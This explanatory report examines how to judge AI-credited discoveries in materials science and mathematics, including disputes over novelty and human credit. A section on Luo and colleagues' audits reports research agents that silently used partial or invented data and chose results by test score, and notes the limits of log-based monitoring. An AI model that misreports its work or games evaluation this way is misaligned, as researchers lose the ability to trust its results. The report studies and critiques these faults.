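The unit distance result had an unusually fast reception. Five years passed before Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's theorem was used in a famous disproof. A lack of early reuse is therefore weak evidence against a result. In an invented example, independent people reuse half of genuine contributions within a year, but only 5% of other results. For a result that starts with a 50% chance of being genuine, reuse within the year raises the chance to 91%, while a year without reuse lowers it only to 34%. If the corresponding rates after one month are 5% and 0.5%, a month without reuse lowers the chance only to 49%, which is little help to anyone who must decide by then.

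Fashion can produce uptake that has little to do with quality. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Senger released an unfinished attempt on the other side of the problem, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), and gave the recent interest as his reason. Fashion can also reduce uptake. Alon told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve Erdős problems because AI now solves them. Reuse that continues after the news coverage ends, like Lemley and Chew's, is less likely to be due to fashion.

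Citations have become harder to interpret as more researchers use AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, but scientists engaged with one another 22% less around AI-assisted work. Researchers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't, so AI may not have caused either difference. Still, a paper can receive many citations from people who take little notice of one another's work.

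Language models also make citations easy to produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of AI agents to work on several fields, and within weeks the agents had written more notes and draft papers than the two researchers could review in months. If such drafts enter the literature, their reference lists will add citations that no person chose. Even careful readers have less time to spare. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

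AI systems can also replicate and reuse results, which is more informative than citing them. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. After 15 rounds, it produced a 22-page draft that arrived at the central design of OpenAI's proof. Unlike the first solver, the team knew that a counterexample existed. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), OpenAI's public model disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. A human checked all the proofs, but an OpenAI employee had given that person free access to the model, so this case would fail a strict test of independence. Both runs are evidence of what the models can do. They are weaker evidence that the original result matters to anyone, because a model attempts whatever problem its user gives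 it, whereas a mathematician who spends a month on an idea gives up other work.

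## Why were some AI discoveries in science and engineering later contested?

A claim to have discovered a new material takes more work to check than a mathematical proof, because somebody has to make the material, identify what they made, and find out whether anyone had made it before. Three of the best-known AI claims in chemistry had problems at one of these steps. Critics have also challenged AI results in biology and computing, though not always successfully.

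### Google DeepMind's list of crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, an AI system that proposes crystals, largely by replacing atoms in known ones, and predicts whether they would be stable. A crystal counts as stable here if no mixture of other compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new structures and listed about 380,000 of them as stable. The paper in *Nature* called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", and the company's publicity compared it to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

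The evidence for each entry was a calculation of its energy. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked whether the entries were also credible, novel and useful, which is close to asking if they were correct, new and significant. They examined 250 entries in one part of the database, then ten picked at random from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

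Their main objection concerns disorder. Atoms of terbium and samarium are so alike that they usually occupy the same set of positions in a crystal at random. GNoME's list includes a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen in which each metal has its own positions. The energy calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero, where this arrangement can have the lowest energy, but the atoms tend to mix at the temperatures chemists use to make most inorganic compounds. The mixed crystal has the same structure as a lanthanum compound that a chemist described in 1960.

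Statistics for GNoME's whole list are more convincing than individual bad examples, which a critic can find in any large database. The list's four most common types of symmetry cover about 35% of its entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which records structures that people have reported from experiments, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers about 1% of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri attribute most of the difference to GNoME's artificial ordering of atoms. They also count 41,667 GNoME entries (11%) that contain elements such as actinium and technetium. Most of these elements are scarce, highly radioactive or both.

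All ten of the random entries had a close relative in the ICSD. If fewer than 74% of the whole list had one, the chance of finding one for all ten would be below 5%. However, a compound with a known relative can still be new. Chemists often count familiar structures with different elements as new compounds, and Google told 404 Media that it had included such entries by design (*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*). The two sides disagree partly about how different a compound must be to count as new.

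Google also said that it stood by all its claims, and that scientists had independently synthesised hundreds of the predicted materials. Those syntheses are evidence that some predictions are correct. But even 900 compounds would be less than a quarter of 1% of the list, and they were not a random sample. If the chemists who made them had never looked at GNoME's list, their work confirms the predictions but doesn't show that anyone used them.

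Researchers also questioned the significance of the crystals on DeepMind's list. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, told 404 Media that people know the properties of only a fraction of the 50,000 or so inorganic crystals already discovered, so it was not clear to her why anyone needed millions more. Cheetham and Seshadri would not call a compound a material until somebody has shown that it does something useful, which DeepMind had not done for the compounds on its list. They still thought the underlying approach was sound, because the overall chemical compositions it produced were credible.

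According to *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, a news article from December 2025, researchers at the University of Liverpool found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's database, along with 43 triplets and one quadruplet. Removing the extra copies would shrink the database by only about 0.3%, but the researchers think that more than 10% of the stable structures may be near duplicates of existing crystals. By then the *Nature* paper had around 1,000 citations and faced calls for retraction.

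### A robot laboratory and its 41 new materials

GNoME only predicted compounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), also published in *Nature* at the same time, described a laboratory that made them, A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix powders, heat them and take an X-ray pattern of the product. Software then checks whether the target compound has formed and changes the recipe if it hasn't. The team reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days without human help. Two more, made with some human intervention, brought the total to 43.

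Nine weeks later, chemists at Princeton and University College London submitted a critique that examined all 43 products. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none were new. They thought about two thirds were probably known disordered compounds that A-Lab had mistaken for the ordered compounds on its target list.

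The mistake is easy to make with X-ray data. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and an analyst adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. An ordered crystal usually has a larger repeating unit than its disordered version, so its pattern has a few extra peaks, which may be faint. The ordered model also has more adjustable numbers, so it can fit the data well even if the crystal is disordered. Leeman and colleagues argue that an analyst should prefer the simpler model unless the extra peaks appear, and should always test whether known compounds explain the pattern equally well. In their view, A-Lab tried to confirm its target without properly ruling out these alternatives.

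A-Lab's novelty check had a related gap. The team chose targets that the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted compounds, labeled "theoretical" because they were missing from the ICSD. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the ICSD lacks many that chemists have reported, so a known disordered compound could pass as a new ordered one. Like "open" in Bloom's database of Erdős problems, "theoretical" means that a particular search found nothing. Three of the products were also not new because other people reported them after DeepMind copied the ICSD but before the A-Lab paper came out.

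The A-Lab team replied in *Nature* in 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", and they removed the word "novel" from the title. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, leaving four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this re-analysis. The team dropped another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, so the final success rate is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

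The critics counted zero successes and the team counted 36, partly because they defined success differently. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that, under the correction, a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success. The critics consider that version a different material, usually one already known. Leeman and colleagues also thought that some patterns fitted mixtures of known compounds better than any version of the target.

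The critics won the argument over novelty, but the claim that A-Lab can choose a recipe, carry it out and usually obtain something close to the target compound still stands. Leeman and colleagues rejected the discoveries but called this ability impressive. The laboratory continues to run, and according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, it now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Unless the identification of products and the search for earlier reports also improve, it could make the same kind of mistake much faster too.

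*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic research, distinguishes Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism of GNoME's list of predictions from the correction to the A-Lab paper, which concerns samples that a robot made. Confirming 36 of A-Lab's products therefore does not confirm the other 380,000 or so entries on GNoME's list. The two disputes are easy to confuse because Google promoted the A-Lab paper alongside its own.

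### The compound that Microsoft made to demonstrate MatterGen

Microsoft knew about the problem of disorder when it released MatterGen in January 2025. MatterGen starts from a random arrangement of atoms and adjusts it step by step into a crystal with the properties a user asked for. Its developers wrote a program to recognise when two ordered structures are versions of the same disordered compound, and used it when measuring how many of MatterGen's proposals were new.

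To show that the system worked in practice, Microsoft researchers used MatterGen to propose materials with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals, which would make them very hard to compress. One proposal was TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. A group in Shenzhen made a sample and measured 169 gigapascals, about 16% below the target. Microsoft's *MatterGen* announcement called it "a novel material" and said its structure matched the proposal, except that the two metals were disordered.

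*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) traced the compound to 1971, when French chemists reported an oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. A Soviet group worked out its structure the next year. The atoms in Microsoft's sample sit in the same positions, within measurement error. The two published descriptions look different only because one is rotated by 90 degrees. The 1972 structure was in the reference collection that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty, and the training data contained three ordered versions of the same oxide.

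Microsoft's compound was supposed to have one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, instead of the equal numbers in the known oxide. Juelsholt concedes that nobody had reported this exact composition. But tantalum and chromium can mix in a continuous range of proportions in this structure, so anyone can name a new composition by choosing an unreported proportion. He would call such a composition a discovery only if it opened up unexplored territory or had unusually good properties. This one did neither, and the known oxide is harder to compress, at 181 gigapascals, which is closer to the 200 that Microsoft had asked for.

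The Shenzhen group also may not have made the intended composition. They assumed that the atoms in the crystal did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated amount of each metal. When Juelsholt re-analysed the published data with realistic vibrations, tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms. The target was 33% and the known compound has 50%, so the sample was slightly closer to the known compound than to the target. He warns that his figure could be wrong, because the developers did not describe their instrument, and he suggests measuring the sample again.

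Juelsholt did not contact MatterGen's developers before publishing. Their original caveat about disorder addresses part of his criticism, but it doesn't explain why their check missed a structure in their own reference collection. His broader conclusion that MatterGen "cannot distinguish between its training data and the compounds it predicts" is too strong for the evidence, because one bad demonstration shows that a novelty check can fail, but not how often it does. He checked the other compounds Microsoft had made public and found no more that had been previously reported, except some iron oxides that the developers had already said were probably disordered.

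### How often do predicted compounds form?

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida give a better idea of how often such predictions fail. They chose 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable, melted the ingredients of each together in an electric arc, and reported every outcome. None of the three databases was GNoME's, but MatterGen was trained on data from two of them, and A-Lab took its targets from one.

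| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| A predicted lowest-energy structure | 6 |
| A different structure with the intended composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another kind of disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Something they could not identify, but not the prediction | 4 |

Only three of the 34 targets (9%) were previously unreported compounds that formed a predicted structure. A fourth formed a previously unknown structure, but not the predicted one, and a 1974 paper had already reported its composition. With so few targets, the 95% confidence interval for the 9% success rate is 2% to 24%. More of the predictions may be correct, because a compound that does not form in an electric arc might still form by a slower method.

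The group had tried to exclude known compounds, but in a later, more thorough literature search it found that three of the targets were already known. One had been in the ICSD all along, but the Materials Project had labelled it theoretical. If people who are specifically testing novelty claims can make this mistake, developers who rely on the same label will make it too.

Predictions with a narrower scope can succeed much more often. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project by Gautier and colleagues, who predicted compounds within a single well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 they tried, all with previously unreported compositions. In another project, on sulphides and selenides, none of 15 candidates formed. An overall success rate for "AI-predicted materials" would therefore be a poor guide to the success rate of any particular list.

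Some of the Florida failures were foreseeable. A separate model estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely a compound is to be disordered. It gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten targets that formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and 20% or less for all four of the new structures. Running a formula through such a model takes almost no time compared with a week in a furnace, so a developer could screen predicted compounds before announcing them.

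### A hypothesis that was half in print

Disputes about novelty are harder to settle when the discovery is an idea. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested it on a question his group had answered in unpublished work. Certain pieces of DNA move between bacteria inside a protein shell, and the group wanted to know how the same pieces reach very different species. A shell needs a tail to enter a cell, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. The group had found that these pieces of DNA build their own shells and then attach tails from many different viruses. After two days, the AI co-scientist ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

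News reports contrasted the two days with the years the group had spent. But in 2023 Penadés's group had published a paper on how the same pieces of DNA steal viral tails to spread. New Scientist reported that the AI system had been working with that paper. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from a much wider range of viruses than the group had thought in 2023. Penadés acknowledged that the parts of the answer were already in print, and credited the system with putting them together.

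The group's experiments had confirmed the hypothesis, so the dispute was about how much of it was new and how much was the system's own. The system could not have taken the final step from the unpublished results unless somebody had leaked them, so this is reasonable evidence that it can combine published findings usefully. The evidence would be stronger if Google had run many such tests and reported them all. The question may also have helped the system, since people who already know an answer tend to ask about exactly the right thing.

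The comparison with the group's years of work is also misleading because the AI system only had to think of the explanation, while the researchers also had to do the experiments. A fair comparison would give other microbiologists the 2023 paper and the same question, and count how many proposed the answer within two days.

### An algorithm that survived its critics

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, drew a similar objection about earlier work, but its result held up well. In May 2025 DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications instead of the usual 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen had found a method for 2×2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. DeepMind described its result, which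 works for complex numbers, as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years.

Readers soon pointed to older methods that seemed as good or better. Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968 that also needs 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, and Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46 in 1970. So 48 was not a record for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers.

But the older methods assume that *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a*. That is true of numbers and usually false of matrices. It matters because a fast method for small matrices is mainly useful as a way to multiply large ones: a program cuts a large matrix into 16 blocks, treats each block as if it were a number, and repeats the process inside each block. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's both allow this, while Winograd's and Waksman's do not. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the process repeats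 five times, and the saving grows from 2% to almost 10%:

**(48 ÷ 49)^5 ≈ 0.90**

DeepMind's claim was therefore correct and new for the kind of algorithm it covered. The critics had mainly shown that short summaries of the claim left out an essential condition. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had found an algorithm that uses 47 multiplications in 2022, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

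Within weeks, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic, working independently of AlphaEvolve's developers, transformed its algorithm into one that also uses 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers. Their version would have failed if the original had been wrong. AlphaEvolve's result is still of modest significance, since theorists already had methods, though impractical ones, that need far fewer multiplications for extremely large matrices.

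### What would have exposed the problems sooner?

| Case | What people disputed | Where the dispute stands | Would an outcome-based indicator have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME's crystals | Correct, new and significant | Google stands by its claims; critics accept the approach but not the scale of the discovery | Yes: attempts by outsiders to make a random sample |
| A-Lab's compounds | Correct and new | The team confirms 36 of 57 targets and no longer claims they are new to science | Not much: chemists re-read the X-ray data within nine weeks |
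| MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ | Correct composition, new, significant | A known structure in slightly different proportions; the exact composition of the sample is uncertain | No: a literature search was enough |
| AI co-scientist's hypothesis | New and the system's own | Correct, but built on a mechanism that was partly in print | Partly: the question was fixed, but its answer was half published |
| AlphaEvolve's algorithm | New | Held up for methods that also work on blocks | Yes: a precisely stated open problem, then independent reuse |

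Novelty was disputed in all five cases, and the October 2025 claims about Erdős problems also failed on novelty. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget for checking should spend much of it on searching for earlier work. In chemistry, that search must include disordered versions of a compound and other ways of describing the same structure, because a search for the exact formula would have missed the disordered relatives of both A-Lab's and Microsoft's compounds.

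There is no sign that anyone had tried and failed to make most of the crystals on GNoME's list, so earlier failures could not help in judging them. The crystals also did not answer open problems. The closest equivalent to an open problem in materials science is a published need, such as a battery material that conducts lithium well and survives the voltages inside a battery. GNoME's list included candidate lithium conductors, but Cheetham and Seshadri objected that many would probably break down in use. Such an objection is possible when a material has to meet a stated requirement, whereas a crystal can be useless and still qualify for a list of stable crystals.

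Independent uptake would have tested these claims, but slowly. The Florida experiment came three years after GNoME, and it tested predictions from other databases. Expert review of public data was much faster. Leeman and colleagues and Juelsholt didn't need to make any materials, because they could fit different models to the X-ray patterns the developers had released. In the dispute about Google's chip layouts, by contrast, outsiders still lacked some of the original data four years later. An evaluator who cannot wait for uptake should therefore ask whether the developer has published enough for a hostile specialist to repeat the analysis.

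These five cases cannot give an error rate for AI discoveries, because this section includes only results that people contested. A search for disputed results would turn up a handful whether developers had announced 50 discoveries or 5,000. The sample also favours prominent announcements, which attract critics, so an obscure result with the same faults could go unchallenged for years. Estimating a rate would require checking a random sample of announced discoveries, each as thoroughly as Leeman and colleagues checked A-Lab's 43 products.

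## How much of a result is the AI's own work?

The argument over the viral-tail hypothesis proposed by Google's AI co-scientist was partly about how much of the idea was the system's own. The same question arises even when nobody doubts that a result is correct and new. An important new theorem can still be weak evidence about the AI system credited with it, because people chose the problem, supplied the idea or steered the search.

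### How people help

People help AI systems in at least five ways, and a finished paper may mention none of them. They choose the problem, and if a specialist picks a question because recent methods have come close to answering it, the specialist has already done some of the research. They put hints in the prompt, such as a promising technique. They can also help by leaving out something misleading, as when the employee who asked Claude about the cryptography seeds didn't mention the false story about a hidden phrase.

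People also select among outputs. A model whose proofs are correct 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 20 tries. An expert who has to pick it out deserves some of the credit, but if Lean is used to check the proofs, no person has helped with the selection, and the low success rate only means that finding a correct proof takes more computation. People also help by repairing outputs, as when two mathematicians worked out the proofs that Aletheia had only outlined.

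Access to unpublished work is the hardest kind of help for outsiders to detect. Such work can reach a model through a prompt, a file or its training data, and a literature search will not find it. The fact that a problem was open is therefore evidence that the model didn't copy a published solution, but the model could still have copied from someone's draft.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, allows four solutions, which would prove either that flows stay smooth (A and B) or that they can break down (C and D). *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that C and D permit a smooth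 external force, so a proof that uses such a force is a legitimate solution.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians based in Spain, developed the strategy behind the solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that a singularity forms. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough, which the prize problem does not allow. By 2023 they had produced a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the force was rough and still had to be made smooth.

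Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on this privately for about a year, using Claude, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and other models. OpenAI started working on it in September 2026. The two chronologies below come mainly from The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

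| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician after hearing that news of their progress has reached the company | Asks for details and offers computing power |
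| 5 September | | Agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI researchers | Finishes the Lean version and proposes a joint release |
| 7 September | Announce their results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof |

The two sides largely agree on these dates but not on how much people contributed to OpenAI's proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge in a message that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

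According to OpenAI's own account, staff steered the agents a good deal. They gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. Later, they used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on, and they switched the agents to a newer version of the model. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof received this guidance.

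Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. This fits OpenAI's account that the hints came from the agents' own results and the staff decided where to direct the effort. But that decision may have mattered a great deal, and nobody knows whether the agents would have made it themselves. The rumour also helped by prompting OpenAI to try, although Buckmaster and Alpöge had actually solved an Euler problem, not a Millennium one. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what the model can do with good management and several million dollars of computing power, but weaker evidence that it could run such a project alone.

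People also disagree about which humans deserve credit. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority for the Euler result with a smooth force and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the paper's named author but acknowledges the work of mathematicians and AI models together. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper. Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge's credit for his own work, and says he only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. No independent party has examined these private conversations.

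### Did unpublished drafts influence OpenAI's model?

Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and, by his account, got no answer. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as adding, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." By October the reported complaint was much stronger. The Week's *Proof* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* column in which Zeynep Tufekci writes that the pair say OpenAI's proof "ripped off their unpublished work".

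On 8 September OpenAI wrote that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release. It said it could not rule out, but thought unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, it told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. This stronger denial covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the year-long project. As quoted, it also leaves out Alpöge's prompts.

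The terms of the pair's Codex accounts also matter. According to Popular AI, OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but doesn't train on content from business products by default. In TNW's view, three disclosures would settle the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what is in the agents' logs.

Buckmaster was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an external force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the strategy, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Suppose a model that had learned from the drafts would take this route 90% of the time, and a model that had learned only from the published papers would take it 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 10% probability that the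 model had learned from the drafts to only 14%.

The Euler results are evidence against simple copying. OpenAI's agents found a singularity with no external force, whereas the pair's proof requires one. An example without a force is the stronger result, since a force of zero is smooth. The pair's drafts also cannot have contained the whole Navier–Stokes proof, because the pair had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version. So even if the drafts influenced the model, the agents still had to complete the last step of the proof.

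The question about the drafts is still open. OpenAI has not published the full logs or the materials behind its internal investigation, and Tufekci asks whether the company would "even be able to tell". Her doubt is reasonable, since even full logs could not rule out the "subconscious plagiarism" that Feng and colleagues worried about. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a Navier–Stokes singularity without an external force, which OpenAI's September proof does not provide. Their result is evidence of how far their own approach could go, but not of what OpenAI's model had learned from it.

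Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration calling AI companies' push to use mathematical problems as benchmarks harmful to mathematics. Tao (2026) published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, the signatories argue that mathematics exists to advance human understanding and that mass-produced proofs endanger this. Not all of them were long-standing critics, since Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Gowers (2026), another medallist, refused to sign and gave his reasons in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*.

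The declaration protested about incentives and did not decide who deserved credit for Navier–Stokes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union had endorsed in June, is more directly relevant because it calls for disclosure, proper attribution and independent review.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Claude's attempts at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

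Everyone agrees that a person helped in this case. Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his expertise played a major role over repeated attempts, whereas almost all the results in OpenAI's October release came from a simple prompt.

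Alpöge is the main source on how the work was divided, and he has reasons to favour either Claude or himself. He works for the company that makes Claude, but he had also been fascinated by the problem all his life. He admits that he released the proof before "having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", so he probably did not supply all of it himself. The length of the code is poor evidence of Claude's originality, because much of it may formalise existing number theory.

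OpenAI's October release included two proofs of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. If those proofs also came from simple prompts, a model can make substantial progress on this subject without expert guidance. But a different company's model produced them, and Alpöge's guidance may have mattered most in getting from the weaker statement to the full one.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) responded to the announcement on 4 December. The institute considers the proof historic but will not yet pay the million-dollar prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Under its rules, mathematicians must understand even a formally verified proof, and the proof must gain broad acceptance. The rules also require publication and a wait of at least two years.

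Understanding the proof would also help with attribution. Someone has to identify the few ideas that make it work before anyone can check whether they came from Alpöge or Claude.

### What logs reveal that papers hide

The most direct way to trace an idea is to find where it first appears in the prompts and logs. Anthropic did something similar when it reconstructed the timelines behind the early claims about Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its Navier–Stokes prompts, but prompts alone don't show what the agents did with them. The logs would be hard to read because a reviewer would have to find the decisive steps among the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while solving that problem.

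*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much logs and code help a reviewer find faults. It studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. The systems had to work out hidden rules for sequences of coloured shapes, a task Luo and colleagues invented so that no solution could be in the training data.

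Some faults could not be seen in the papers. In 20 runs of one experiment, Agent Laboratory once used only part of the data and once made up its own, and neither paper disclosed this. Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. They should not choose by score on the final test data, because a result may score highest by chance. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate results and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate that was worst by other measures had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, but had never chosen it before the reversal.

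Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for four kinds of fault, with 200 examples for each kind, half of them faulty.

| What the AI reviewer saw | Faulty projects it caught | Sound projects it wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Its warnings had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, compared with 2.6 when it also had the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it would raise many false alarms where faults are rare. If 10% of projects were faulty, only about 22% of its warnings would be correct.

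The reviewer was a 2025 model, and a current one might do better. But the test may also have been too easy, because Luo and colleagues inserted some of the faults by hand and changed the logs to match, whereas a real system might leave no record of what it did wrong. The faults also concerned research methods, not credit. Logs can record that a user suggested an idea during a session, but not what a model absorbed in training.

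### Running the search again

Rerunning a system without a hint shows how much the hint mattered. Luo and colleagues asked the two systems to choose datasets for testing a method, with and without the best known score on each dataset in the prompt. With the scores, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices were from the easiest group, compared with 18% without them. Removing the scores hardly affected Agent Laboratory, which mostly picked the first four datasets on the list either way. Reading a prompt is therefore not enough to judge how much help it gave.

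OpenAI could rerun the Navier–Stokes search without giving the agents the Euler solution, but a single failure would prove little, because agents with a 50% chance of succeeding without it would still fail half the time. Each run could also cost millions of dollars. The Euler stage would be much cheaper to repeat, since it took about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents use 240,000 in a day. The pair's drafts would also have been most useful at that stage.

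To find out whether the drafts mattered, OpenAI would need a model whose training data did not include them. If that model solved the Euler problem, the drafts would have been unnecessary. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because a model trained earlier is usually weaker in other ways. The fairest comparison would be between two models that differed only in whether their training data included the disputed sessions, but training a large model twice is extremely expensive.

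Giving the same people a weaker model would help separate their contribution from the system's. Alpöge cannot repeat his search this way, because he now knows the result. An organiser could instead take new problems with unpublished solutions, like those in First Proof, and randomly assign mathematicians a stronger or weaker model for each. Running the same model without an expert would show how much the experts add.

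Cutting a system off from the network prevents it from looking up an answer, but doesn't change what it learned in training. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says the company's agents had no live web access. That claim depends on OpenAI's monitoring, and TNW notes that no monitoring system caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki.

| Test | Where somebody has done it | What remains a proposal |
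|---|---|---|
| Examining prompts and logs | Luo and colleagues' audits; Anthropic's follow-up of claims about Mythos Preview | An independent review of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes logs |
| Rerunning without a hint | Luo and colleagues' removal of the best known scores | A Navier–Stokes search without the Euler solution |
| Using a model trained before a key source | No known case for Navier–Stokes or Riemann | An Euler search by a model that cannot have seen the drafts |
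| Giving the same people a weaker model | No known case for Navier–Stokes or Riemann | A randomised trial on problems with unpublished solutions |
| Isolating the system from the network | FrontierMath Erdős and OpenProblemBench | Outside confirmation of the isolation OpenAI reports |

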